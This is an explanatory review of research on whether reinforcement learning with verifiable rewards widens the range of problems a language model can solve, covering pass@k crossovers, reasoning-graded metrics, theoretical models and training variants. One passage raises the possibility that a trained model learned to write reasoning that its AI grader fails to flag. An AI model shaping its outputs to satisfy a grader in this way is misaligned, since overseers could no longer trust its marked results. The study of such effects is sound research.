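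Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in visual reasoning. Their programming models included CodeR1-Zero, which started from a Qwen model that could already follow instructions and trained on 12,000 problems, and DeepCoder-14B, which started from a model distilled from R1. For visual reasoning, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and removed the multiple-choice questions from the tests.

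The right-hand ends of these curves are less precise than they look. The pass@k formula reduces noise by averaging over many possible sets of $k$ attempts, but Yue and colleagues drew only as many attempts as the largest $k$ they plotted. At that $k$ there is only one possible set, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. A problem that a model solves on average once in a thousand attempts would count as solved in about 64% of such tests.

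In slides for NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a Mistral model that they describe as near the frontier in reasoning. They say their conclusion held for this model too. On their project page, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base model's abilities, and they accept that larger models and more training data could change the result.

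### How the curves cross

A model's average can improve while its coverage shrinks. For example, suppose the base model solves an easy problem with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.02, and training raises the easy problem's probability to 0.9 but lowers the hard one's to 0.001. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this over the two problems.

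| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| 16 | 0.638 | 0.508 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.531 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.613 |

The trained model's average pass@1 is much higher, at 0.45 against 0.26, but the base model overtakes it between three and four attempts. By then the trained model almost always solves the easy problem, and its chance of solving the hard one stays low for many more attempts. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who needs one answer, and the base model is better for someone who can check 256.

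Given 5,000 attempts, the trained model would still have a more than 99% chance of solving the hard problem at least once. A crossover therefore shows only that the model has become less likely to solve some problems, not that it has lost the ability to solve them.

Qwen2.5-7B's results on Minerva look much like this example. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had no successes.

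### Which problems each model solves

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved, since averages don't show whether they are the same ones. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of 51 consecutive problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

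These numbers are small. If four AIME problems were each solved by only one of the two models, with even odds of which, the same model would solve all four in one of every eight such comparisons. The programming list also shows that a trained model can solve a new problem while solving fewer in total. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports this on a larger scale, with some problems becoming solvable during training while others can no longer be solved.

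The number of attempts can determine whether a trained model appears to solve problems that its starting model cannot. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron reported that, with 64 attempts per problem, it solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model, a distilled Qwen with 7 billion parameters, did not. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more attempts, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120.

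So the starting model could solve all four, but one success in thousands of attempts is of little use. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the probability matters. They suggest that reinforcement learning might find a solution that appears once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but is very unlikely to find one that appears once in 10 billion.

On long tasks, it is hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. Suppose a task has 15 steps and a base model gets each one right 40% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model completes the task 46% of the time. The base model could already sometimes do each step, but few people would say it could do the whole task. Most problems in these experiments require a single answer or program, so they give little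 evidence about agents that work for hours.

### Could the base model have written the trained model's solutions?

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim as well, that the base model can already produce the reasoning in the trained model's solutions. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a given model. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a problem $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = (q_1 \, q_2 \cdots q_T)^{-1/T},$$

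where $q_t$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th token, given the problem and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean less predictable text. Measured with the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions. In other words, they resembled text that the base model was especially likely to write.

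This is the weakest part of the paper's evidence. It covers only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity is also an average, so it can be low even when a few decisive steps are very unlikely. For example, if the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 and the other ten a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is about 1.16. That is lower than the 1.25 of a solution in which every token has a probability of 0.8. If the problem can't be solved without the ten unlikely tokens, the base model would get all ten right about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

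### Six algorithms, and longer training

The results might depend on the training algorithm, so Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms on the same 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. To compare the algorithms, they defined a sampling-efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. If 256 attempts are enough for the base model to solve every problem it can, the gap measures how far the trained model is from solving that same share of problems in one attempt.

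| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | Gap | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

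The gaps calculated from the published scores range from 41.0 to 45.3 points, though the paper's text gives a narrower range of 42.6 to 43.9. The gap was large for every algorithm and differed little between them. But part of it may be impossible to close, because the base model's 256 attempts can include lucky guesses that no training would turn into reliable answers.

The pass@256 results support the paper's main claim less well. Three of the six trained models matched or slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test, and all six beat it on MATH-500, by at most 1.2 points, or six problems. At this stage of training, the models had become far more accurate on a single attempt with almost no loss of coverage.

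The loss appeared as training continued. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test rose from 25.1 to 28.3 while pass@256 fell from 68.3 to 63.9. On MATH-500, pass@256 fell from 97.2 to 95.4, just below the base model's score. This is better evidence of shrinking coverage than most of the other comparisons, because the model, data and algorithm stayed the same.

Later work broadly agrees about ordinary RLVR. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that it brought limited gains at large $k$ and that some results fell below the base model's at pass@256. A training method that accounted for what the model could already solve did better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts, which doesn't require working anything out. Trained models had a clear lead over base models with up to 64 attempts, but the lead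 shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly made it easier for models to retrieve facts they already held.

### Distillation as a contrast

The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating R1's solutions, scored clearly above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every $k$ tested. Oat-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RLVR learns only from the model's own attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that distillation can change which solutions are available to the model, while RLVR without outside exploration mostly changes how often the model produces the solutions it already has.

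The contrast is real, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the distilled model learned from the solutions of a far larger model, R1, while Oat-Zero was only graded on its own work. R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and we can't tell from this comparison whether it gained anything new from that training. Huan and colleagues found that imitation damaged skills outside mathematics, which a coverage curve in mathematics wouldn't show.

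### Lucky guesses

The main objection to all of these results is that pass@k gives full credit for a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing, with 1,024 tries at each of the 30 problems, would solve about 19 of them, the same number that the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved.

Models don't guess that evenly, but guessing could still bias the comparison. A model whose wrong answers are spread over many values will hit the right one by accident more often than a model that repeats the same wrong answer. If training makes answers more uniform, the base model will be right by accident more often than the trained one.

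Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the AIME problems without any reasoning and dropped those it got right only occasionally, since these seemed easy to guess. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same as before. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%, and counted how many problems had at least one sound solution.

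| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6, with one more unclear | 4 of 6 |
| Visual reasoning | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The checks make it hard to argue that the base models were only guessing. But the crossover would require the base models to solve more problems with sound reasoning than the trained models do, and the checks don't establish that. The counts are nearly equal, and they cover different problems for each model, because problems that the trained model now solves often are no longer on its list.

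Marking the reasoning is also harder than it sounds. One of the solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is a base model's answer to a problem about a town of 900 people who own various combinations of four items. The model has to find how many own all four. It adds the four ownership totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then works out $437 + 2 \cdot 234$ as 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the model gets the right answer, 73. A lenient marker might reasonably pass the solution because its final method is sound, but a strict one wouldn't.

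### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replaced pass@k with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. An attempt counts only if its chain of thought and its final answer are both correct. If $D$ of a model's $G$ attempts at a problem meet that standard, the score is

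$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

This measure uses the usual formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If a model gives the right answer in 10 of 1,000 attempts but reasons correctly in only two of those 10, its score for 100 attempts falls from about 0.65 to 0.19.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, mark each one three times. They instructed it to look for calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and missing steps, even where the final answer was right. They then reported separate results for accepting solutions that the model had approved at least once, at least twice or all three times. They also checked many of the verdicts themselves, especially for problems where some final answers were correct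 but the model had approved none of the reasoning.

The grader rejected one of the base model's solutions to a problem about finding a bound on the diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where the diagonals meet, but it still reached the right answer, 480. This solution is much closer to a lucky guess than the one with two cancelling slips, but under its instructions the grader would count the errors in both against the model.

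Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they marked only the answers, the base model overtook the trained model, as in the earlier study. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorised its solutions.

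The gains at every $K$ don't extend to the other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23 the effect was small, because the base model could also solve most of the problems soundly given enough attempts. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A different model, trained from a distilled one, had no clear lead at large $K$ even on the AIME. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, Wen and colleagues claimed that RLVR can improve correct reasoning "for all values of K", without limiting this to particular benchmarks.

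The three verdicts offer less protection than they seem to, because the same grader marks the same text each time and is likely to repeat its mistakes. If its mistakes were independent, a grader that wrongly passed a flawed solution 10% of the time would pass it all three times only once in a thousand. Wen and colleagues also mention another possible explanation for their results, that training taught the model to write reasoning in which this particular grader finds no errors.

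In one experiment that doesn't depend on the grader, the researchers trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate solutions written at different stages of the reinforcement learning. Copies that imitated later solutions did better on the AIME, and imitating the final model's solutions nearly reproduced its accuracy. So the solutions had improved in a way that another model could learn from. This held even for solutions that the grader had marked as flawed, which suggests that the grader misses part of what makes a solution useful.

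### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a theory of how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. It rests on an assumption they call the Logic Prior, that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Call these two probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\alpha > \beta$, and let $p_c$ be the probability that the model reasons soundly. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are

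$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so on average the update makes sound reasoning more likely. Suppose the model reasons soundly 20% of the time, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The average advantage is then about $+1.46$ for sound attempts and $-0.36$ for unsound ones.

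The assumption can fail, because a base model may have a bad habit that happens to produce right answers on some kind of problem. Training would then strengthen the habit. Even where the assumption holds, an unsound attempt with the right answer still earns a positive advantage. In their training run, Wen and colleagues found that after 400 steps the model answered many training questions correctly almost every time, but typically only about 70% of the correct answers came with sound reasoning. Once every attempt in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero, so the reward can't correct the remaining errors in reasoning.

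The theorem also doesn't settle whether RLVR adds abilities. It implies that sound reasoning becomes more common on the training problems, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' view. If $p_c$ is zero, training has no sound attempts to reinforce. As Wen and colleagues say, the theorem gives no guarantee for new problems, so the case for wider coverage rests on their AIME results.

### Code is harder to guess

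Both groups treat plain pass@k as reliable for code because a guess rarely passes a thorough set of tests, but they reached opposite results.

Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook the trained ones when both got many attempts at each problem. But when Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its starting model on six versions of LiveCodeBench, the trained model kept a clear lead on most of them with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead on the one version they tested it on. With many attempts, its lead came entirely from medium and hard problems, since both models eventually solved nearly all the easy ones.

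Lucky guesses can't explain this disagreement, so the likely causes are the models and their training. Starting from a distilled model isn't enough to explain it, because DeepCoder-14B also started from one, and Yue and colleagues report the usual crossover for that model.

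## Why does the base model catch up, and can training widen what a model can solve?

The base model catches up over many attempts because training can make the trained model even less likely to find solutions that the base model finds only rarely. One explanation is that training samples only a small number of attempts, and another is that methods of solution compete with each other. Under either explanation, training could still add something new, and several groups report that it does. Their evidence comes from open-weight models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters.

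### How a rare solution disappears

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Given 256 attempts, it succeeds at least once about 92% of the time, so a coverage test will usually count the problem as solved. But training often samples only 8 attempts per problem, and all 8 fail about 92% of the time. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, so most visits to this problem don't make the correct solution more likely.

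| Success rate on one attempt | Chance that all 8 training attempts fail | Chance of at least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 43.0% | over 99.9% |

Even over 20 passes through the training data, a solution that stays at 1% has a 20% chance of never appearing. Its probability may also fall. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that the harm comes from updates on other problems, which change the same parameters, rather than from the failed groups themselves, which don't reward a wrong answer. As training makes the methods that work on easier problems more likely, the model may stop producing the unusual one that this problem needs. If the solution's probability drops to 0.01%, even 256 attempts will include it only 2.5% of the time.

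With unlimited samples, and with each problem taken on its own, the rare solution would win. Suppose the correct solution starts with probability $w$, and training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is a new probability of

$$p = \frac{w\,e^{\beta}}{w\,e^{\beta} + 1 - w},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means stronger training. This grows with $\beta$ whenever $w$ is above zero. For $w = 0.01$ and $\beta = 5$, it gives about 60%. The paper therefore attributes the loss to small samples combined with shared parameters, and not to the objective itself.

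### Where the losses should fall

If this account is right, the damage should affect only problems the base model solves occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* sorts problems into four groups by the base model's success rate on one attempt.

| Group | Success rate | Expected effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 60% | More reliable answers |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | More reliable answers |
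| Boundary | about 0.2% to 10% | Loss of rare solutions |
| Out of reach | below about 0.2% | Little to lose |

The lower limit of the boundary group is the rate at which 256 attempts have a 40% chance of including a success.

The paper tested the prediction with three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B and a diagnostic set of 3,000 problems. On the boundary problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points on average. The paper also tested a modified method that gives the base model eight attempts at each training problem. If all eight fail, training no longer rewards answers to that problem and only keeps the model close to its original behaviour on it. With this change, pass@256 on the boundary problems ended about 2 points above the base model's. On the full Omni-MATH test, pass@256 rose from 69.1% to 73.0%, and pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 29.0%.

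These numbers need an independent check before they can be treated as strong evidence. The paper reports 654 boundary problems that the model could no longer solve after GRPO, but only 201 such problems across all four groups, and both counts can't be true of the same 3,000 problems. Its first GRPO run also has exactly the same pass@1 and pass@256 as Yue and colleagues' GRPO run on both Omni-MATH and MATH-500. Separate training runs would hardly ever match to the decimal on all four scores, yet the paper describes every value as a direct measurement from its own runs. The arithmetic alone makes the mechanism plausible, but this study adds little evidence for it.

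### Training as a reweighting of fixed strategies

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains the crossover without relying on small samples. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 that has not been through peer review. In its mathematical model, a language model has a fixed set of solution strategies and picks one at random for each attempt. Strategy $j$ has weight $w_j$, the probability that the model picks it, and solves problem $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$. The chance of solving $x$ in one attempt is therefore

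$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}.$$

Let $f_j$ be the average success rate of strategy $j$ over all problems. Liu shows that an idealised form of reinforcement learning changes the weights according to

$$w_{\tau,j} \propto w_{0,j}\, e^{\tau f_j},$$

where $w_{0,j}$ is the strategy's weight in the base model and $\tau$ measures the amount of training. Strategies that work on many problems gain weight exponentially, at the expense of strategies that work on few.

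Suppose strategy A always solves the same 80% of problems and never the rest, while strategy B always solves only the other 20%. Then $f_A = 0.8$ and $f_B = 0.2$. If the base model picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, training with $\tau = 5$ multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by $e^{5(0.8-0.2)} = e^3 \approx 20$. The trained model picks A about 96.8% of the time and B about 3.2%.

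| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

After training, the model succeeds much more often on a single attempt, but the base model does better when both get three or more attempts. Strategy B is always right on its own problems, but training reduces its weight because those problems are a minority, not because of missed samples.

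Liu assumes exclusive specialisation, meaning that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. The strategies' weights add up to 1, so raising one strategy's weight must lower another's, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that only the other strategy can solve. Liu concludes that, under these assumptions, any training that raises pass@1 must make the model worse at some problems.

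That alone doesn't produce a crossover, because the loss might fall on problems that the model still solves often. Under the second assumption, fine coverage, only strategies with below-average success can solve the base model's hardest problems. The formula always reduces the weight of below-average strategies, so the hardest problems become harder. The model eventually solves everything else, so these problems determine the comparison at large $k$, and the base model must overtake the trained one.

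Both explanations apply only if the problems share something. Liu proves that if every problem had its own weights, exact training would never lower the success rate on any of them. In this model, a crossover happens because many different problems share one set of preferences.

### Does the theorem settle the matter?

Liu asks whether the crossover means that training failed to add reasoning or is a passing phase that more training would remove. Liu writes, "We settle the question with a theorem," and concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve.

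The theorem can't settle this because it assumes that training changes only how often the model picks each strategy, not which strategies it has or their success rates $q_{xj}$. In the example above, suppose that practice also teaches the model to use strategy A on B's problems, with a 40% success rate. After training, the success rate on those problems is $0.968 \cdot 0.4 + 0.032 \approx 0.42$, slightly up from 0.40, while the rate on A's problems has risen from 0.60 to 0.97. Because the success rate has risen on every problem, the trained model leads at every $k$. The two sides disagree about whether language models learn in this way.

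Exclusive specialisation is also a demanding assumption, and Liu gives a counterexample showing that it isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. Suppose a model uses one specialist method 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Each method always solves its own problem and solves the other's 90% of the time, so the model solves the two problems 96% and 94% of the time. A third method solves both 96% of the time, and always solves a third problem that the specialists solve half the time. Switching entirely to the third method would improve the model's success rate on two of the three problems and leave the other unchanged. Real models may often be in this position, because mathematical techniques overlap a great deal.

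The proofs also contain a slip. The appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem, which contradicts exclusive specialisation. This assumption would also make fine coverage impossible, because every strategy would have to be below the average of all strategies. The proofs of the two main results don't seem to use the assumption, so removing it would probably fix the proofs.

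Liu says the claims hold for the mathematical model, not for any particular language model. The paper's only evidence from language models is a reading of published pass@k curves from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, whose numbers are in doubt. In those curves, the modified training method beat the base model at every measured $k$. Liu replies that the base model still overtakes it somewhere beyond 256 attempts. That may be true, but a disadvantage that appears only after 256 attempts matters much less in practice.

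The theorem still shows that a crossover can happen even if the model hasn't learned badly, because favouring methods that usually work is enough to cause one. It can't show that reinforcement learning does nothing more than favour those methods.

### Problems gained and lost during training

Researchers can find out whether training adds anything by following individual problems through a training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, from June 2026, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model was trained for 20 complete passes through about 7,500 competition problems, with 8 attempts per problem in each pass. At six points in the run, it made 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

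They attribute the crossover to most of the training going to problems that can't add coverage. If a problem's success rate is $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises its pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For $k = 256$, this multiplier is 256 when $p$ is zero and about 20 when $p$ is 1%. At 12.5%, the rate that one success in eight attempts suggests, it is less than a trillionth. Further training on such a problem, which the researchers call overtraining, makes the answer more reliable but barely changes the chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, and it keeps narrowing the range of what the model writes.

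The later part of the run fits the description. Between epochs 5 and 20, the last three-quarters of the training, average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Of the 976 test problems, the base model had failed 265 on all 256 attempts. The trained model solved some of these.

| Of the 265 problems the base model had not solved | After 2 epochs | After 20 epochs |
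|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 70 | 38 |
| Solved at least twice | 27 | 17 |
| Solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

After 20 epochs, the model also failed to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. The base model had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times each, so bad luck in sampling can't explain many of those 32 failures.

Chance could explain many of the gains. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% yields no successes in 256 attempts about 46% of the time, and the same untrained model might easily solve it in the next 256. The researchers calculated that chance alone would put all of a problem's successes in the later test 50% of the time if it had one success, and about 3% of the time if it had five. Only three of the new problems reach five successes at either point in the table, and among 265 problems, one or two could do so by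 chance.

The base model's pass@k scores can be used to estimate roughly how many gains to expect without training. When its attempts doubled from 128 to 256, it solved about 38 more problems across the three benchmarks. If another doubling added slightly fewer, a second set of 256 attempts would solve perhaps 30 to 35 of the 265 problems. This estimate is rough partly because the study seems to have marked answers more leniently for the pass@k scores than for its problem counts. The trained model solved 70 of the problems after two epochs, about twice the estimate, which suggests some real widening early in training. At the end of training it solved 38, about as many as extra attempts alone would be expected to solve.

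The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. A group of failures contains no correct solution to reinforce, but this version of the training gives each failed attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it to the rest of the group, so the model becomes less likely to repeat its wrong answers. It then spreads its attempts over other possibilities, some of which are right. This gain in coverage is closer to a better search than to learning a new method.

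Based on these findings, the researchers designed a training method that gives more weight to problems with few successes and skips those with many. It raised pass@1 over the base model by between 2.5 and 12.7 points on four benchmarks. Its pass@256 matched the base model's on OlympiadBench, was less than half a point higher on MATH-500 and Minerva, and rose from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. Each method had only one training run, so the three extra AIME problems are weak evidence of a gain. The other results show that a model can become much more accurate on one attempt without losing coverage at 256. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how people usually run the training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also found that stopping a run after five epochs preserved most of the coverage that the full run lost on OlympiadBench, though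 pass@1 was about two points lower than with the full run.

### A little help from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also from June 2026, reports a much larger widening. Its method has three steps, which the researchers repeated three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

1. Give the current model 256 attempts at each training problem, to find out which problems it solves easily, rarely or not at all.
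2. Choose 20 to 43 problems that it solves rarely or not at all, and train it to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions to them.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

The second step matters because GRPO samples answers in small groups and needs at least one success in a group to learn from it. If a few examples raise the success rate on a type of problem from 0.2% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight contains a success rises from about 2% to 34%, and GRPO can then raise the success rate further.

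The curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 to 9.8 points above the base models' average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Before the curriculum, there were 538 cases in which one of the five models failed a problem on all 256 attempts. Afterward, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had previously solved, which left 350 unsolved.

This result can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The study compares the base models, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, but it doesn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied only 20 to 43 worked solutions per round, far fewer than distillation normally uses, but they were for exactly the problems where the model had no correct solutions of its own to reinforce. As Yue and colleagues argued, a teacher can supply reasoning that the base model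 lacks.

Some of the starting scores are also hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to mark other models' mathematics, scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt. The marking program may have failed to find its answers, or its replies may have been cut off. If they were cut off, some of the 226 newly solved cases come from models learning to finish in time. The study reports 86 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not solve before the curriculum, but its pass@256 scores imply about 53.

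In both this study and the one on overtraining, "unsolved" means no success in 256 attempts, which shows only that the success rate is below about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. No finite number of failures could show that the base model can never solve these problems, but the studies can show a change from solving them rarely or never to solving them sometimes. For a user who can run 256 attempts, that is a real gain in what the model can do, even if the base model would have found the same solutions with enough attempts.

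### Longer runs and larger groups

If small samples cause the loss, training for longer or sampling more attempts might prevent it. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known case for longer training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, credits ProRL with showing that reasoning can keep improving over thousands of training steps. *BroRL* (2025) goes further and says ProRL showed that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

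This seems to conflict with the overtraining results, where coverage fell as training went on. But that run lasted only 140 steps and went over the same 7,500 problems 20 times, so the drop may come more from repetition than from length. Yue and colleagues also saw coverage fall between steps 150 and 450, so a long run doesn't widen coverage by itself.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that about 86% of the change in the model's internal features happened within the first 50 steps, and that most of the early improvement was in the format of the answers. When the researchers resumed training from an apparent plateau for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Someone who stopped at the plateau would have concluded that the training taught little except formatting.

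The same study looked for problems that had been out of the base model's reach. It used 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, and got right after training. Given 64 random attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. These were never very hard for it, though, since it solved them 23.5% of the time with one random attempt and 60% with four. The result is therefore little evidence about problems that the base model fails hundreds of times in a row.

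*BroRL* samples more attempts per problem instead of training for more steps. It proves that larger groups weaken a harmful term in the update, which comes from responses that the model could have written but didn't sample. Larger groups are also more likely to include rare solutions. A solution that the model finds in 1% of attempts is missing from 92% of groups of 8, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. The larger groups require 64 times as many attempts per problem, and a solution that appears once in a million attempts would still be missing from almost all of them.

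In some long training runs, performance jumps suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on synthetic programming puzzles and on programs that simulate bouncing balls, and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on more of the puzzles. In each case, the share of training problems on which the model passed every test stayed low for a long time, then rose abruptly. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. One run eventually collapsed when training continued.

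The shape of the curve doesn't by itself show that the model discovered a new procedure. Suppose a correct procedure starts at one success in 10,000 attempts and training doubles its probability every 50 steps. It succeeds 1.3% of the time after 350 steps and 82% of the time after 650. The graph shows a long plateau followed by a sharp rise, although training has been amplifying the same rare solution from the start. Distinguishing discovery from amplification would require sampling the starting model enough times to detect a procedure it writes once in 10,000 attempts.

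### Combining skills the model already has

Another way to look for new abilities is to control what a model knows before reinforcement learning begins. In a 2025 experiment described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and use the skill in new settings. A model that has the parts of a solution may therefore be able to learn the full solution, even if it has never produced one.

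A model does need to learn the separate skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) taught Llama-3.2-1B the separate skills by imitation, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that combine them. The model scored 36.9% on the hardest kind of test, where it had no examples of the combination. A model that had instead imitated complete solutions to combined tasks did better on familiar kinds of question but worse on this test.

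The training also has to include combinations of operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared copies of a model trained on single operations, such as one change to a list of numbers, with copies trained on sequences of operations. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to length 30. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but didn't reliably help with sequences. Training on sequences substantially improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations.

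*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics. It joins two problems so that the answer to the first supplies a number needed in the second, trains models on these pairs, and tests them on chains of three. It compares these models with ones trained by reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
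|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains on longer chains than the models had practised, but greater reliability could also explain them. If a model must solve three independent problems in a row, a success rate of 74% per problem gives about 40% for the chain, and 89% gives about 70%. The 4-billion-parameter model's whole improvement could therefore come from making fewer mistakes at each step. The scores are also averages over single attempts, so they don't show what the other model could have solved with hundreds of tries.

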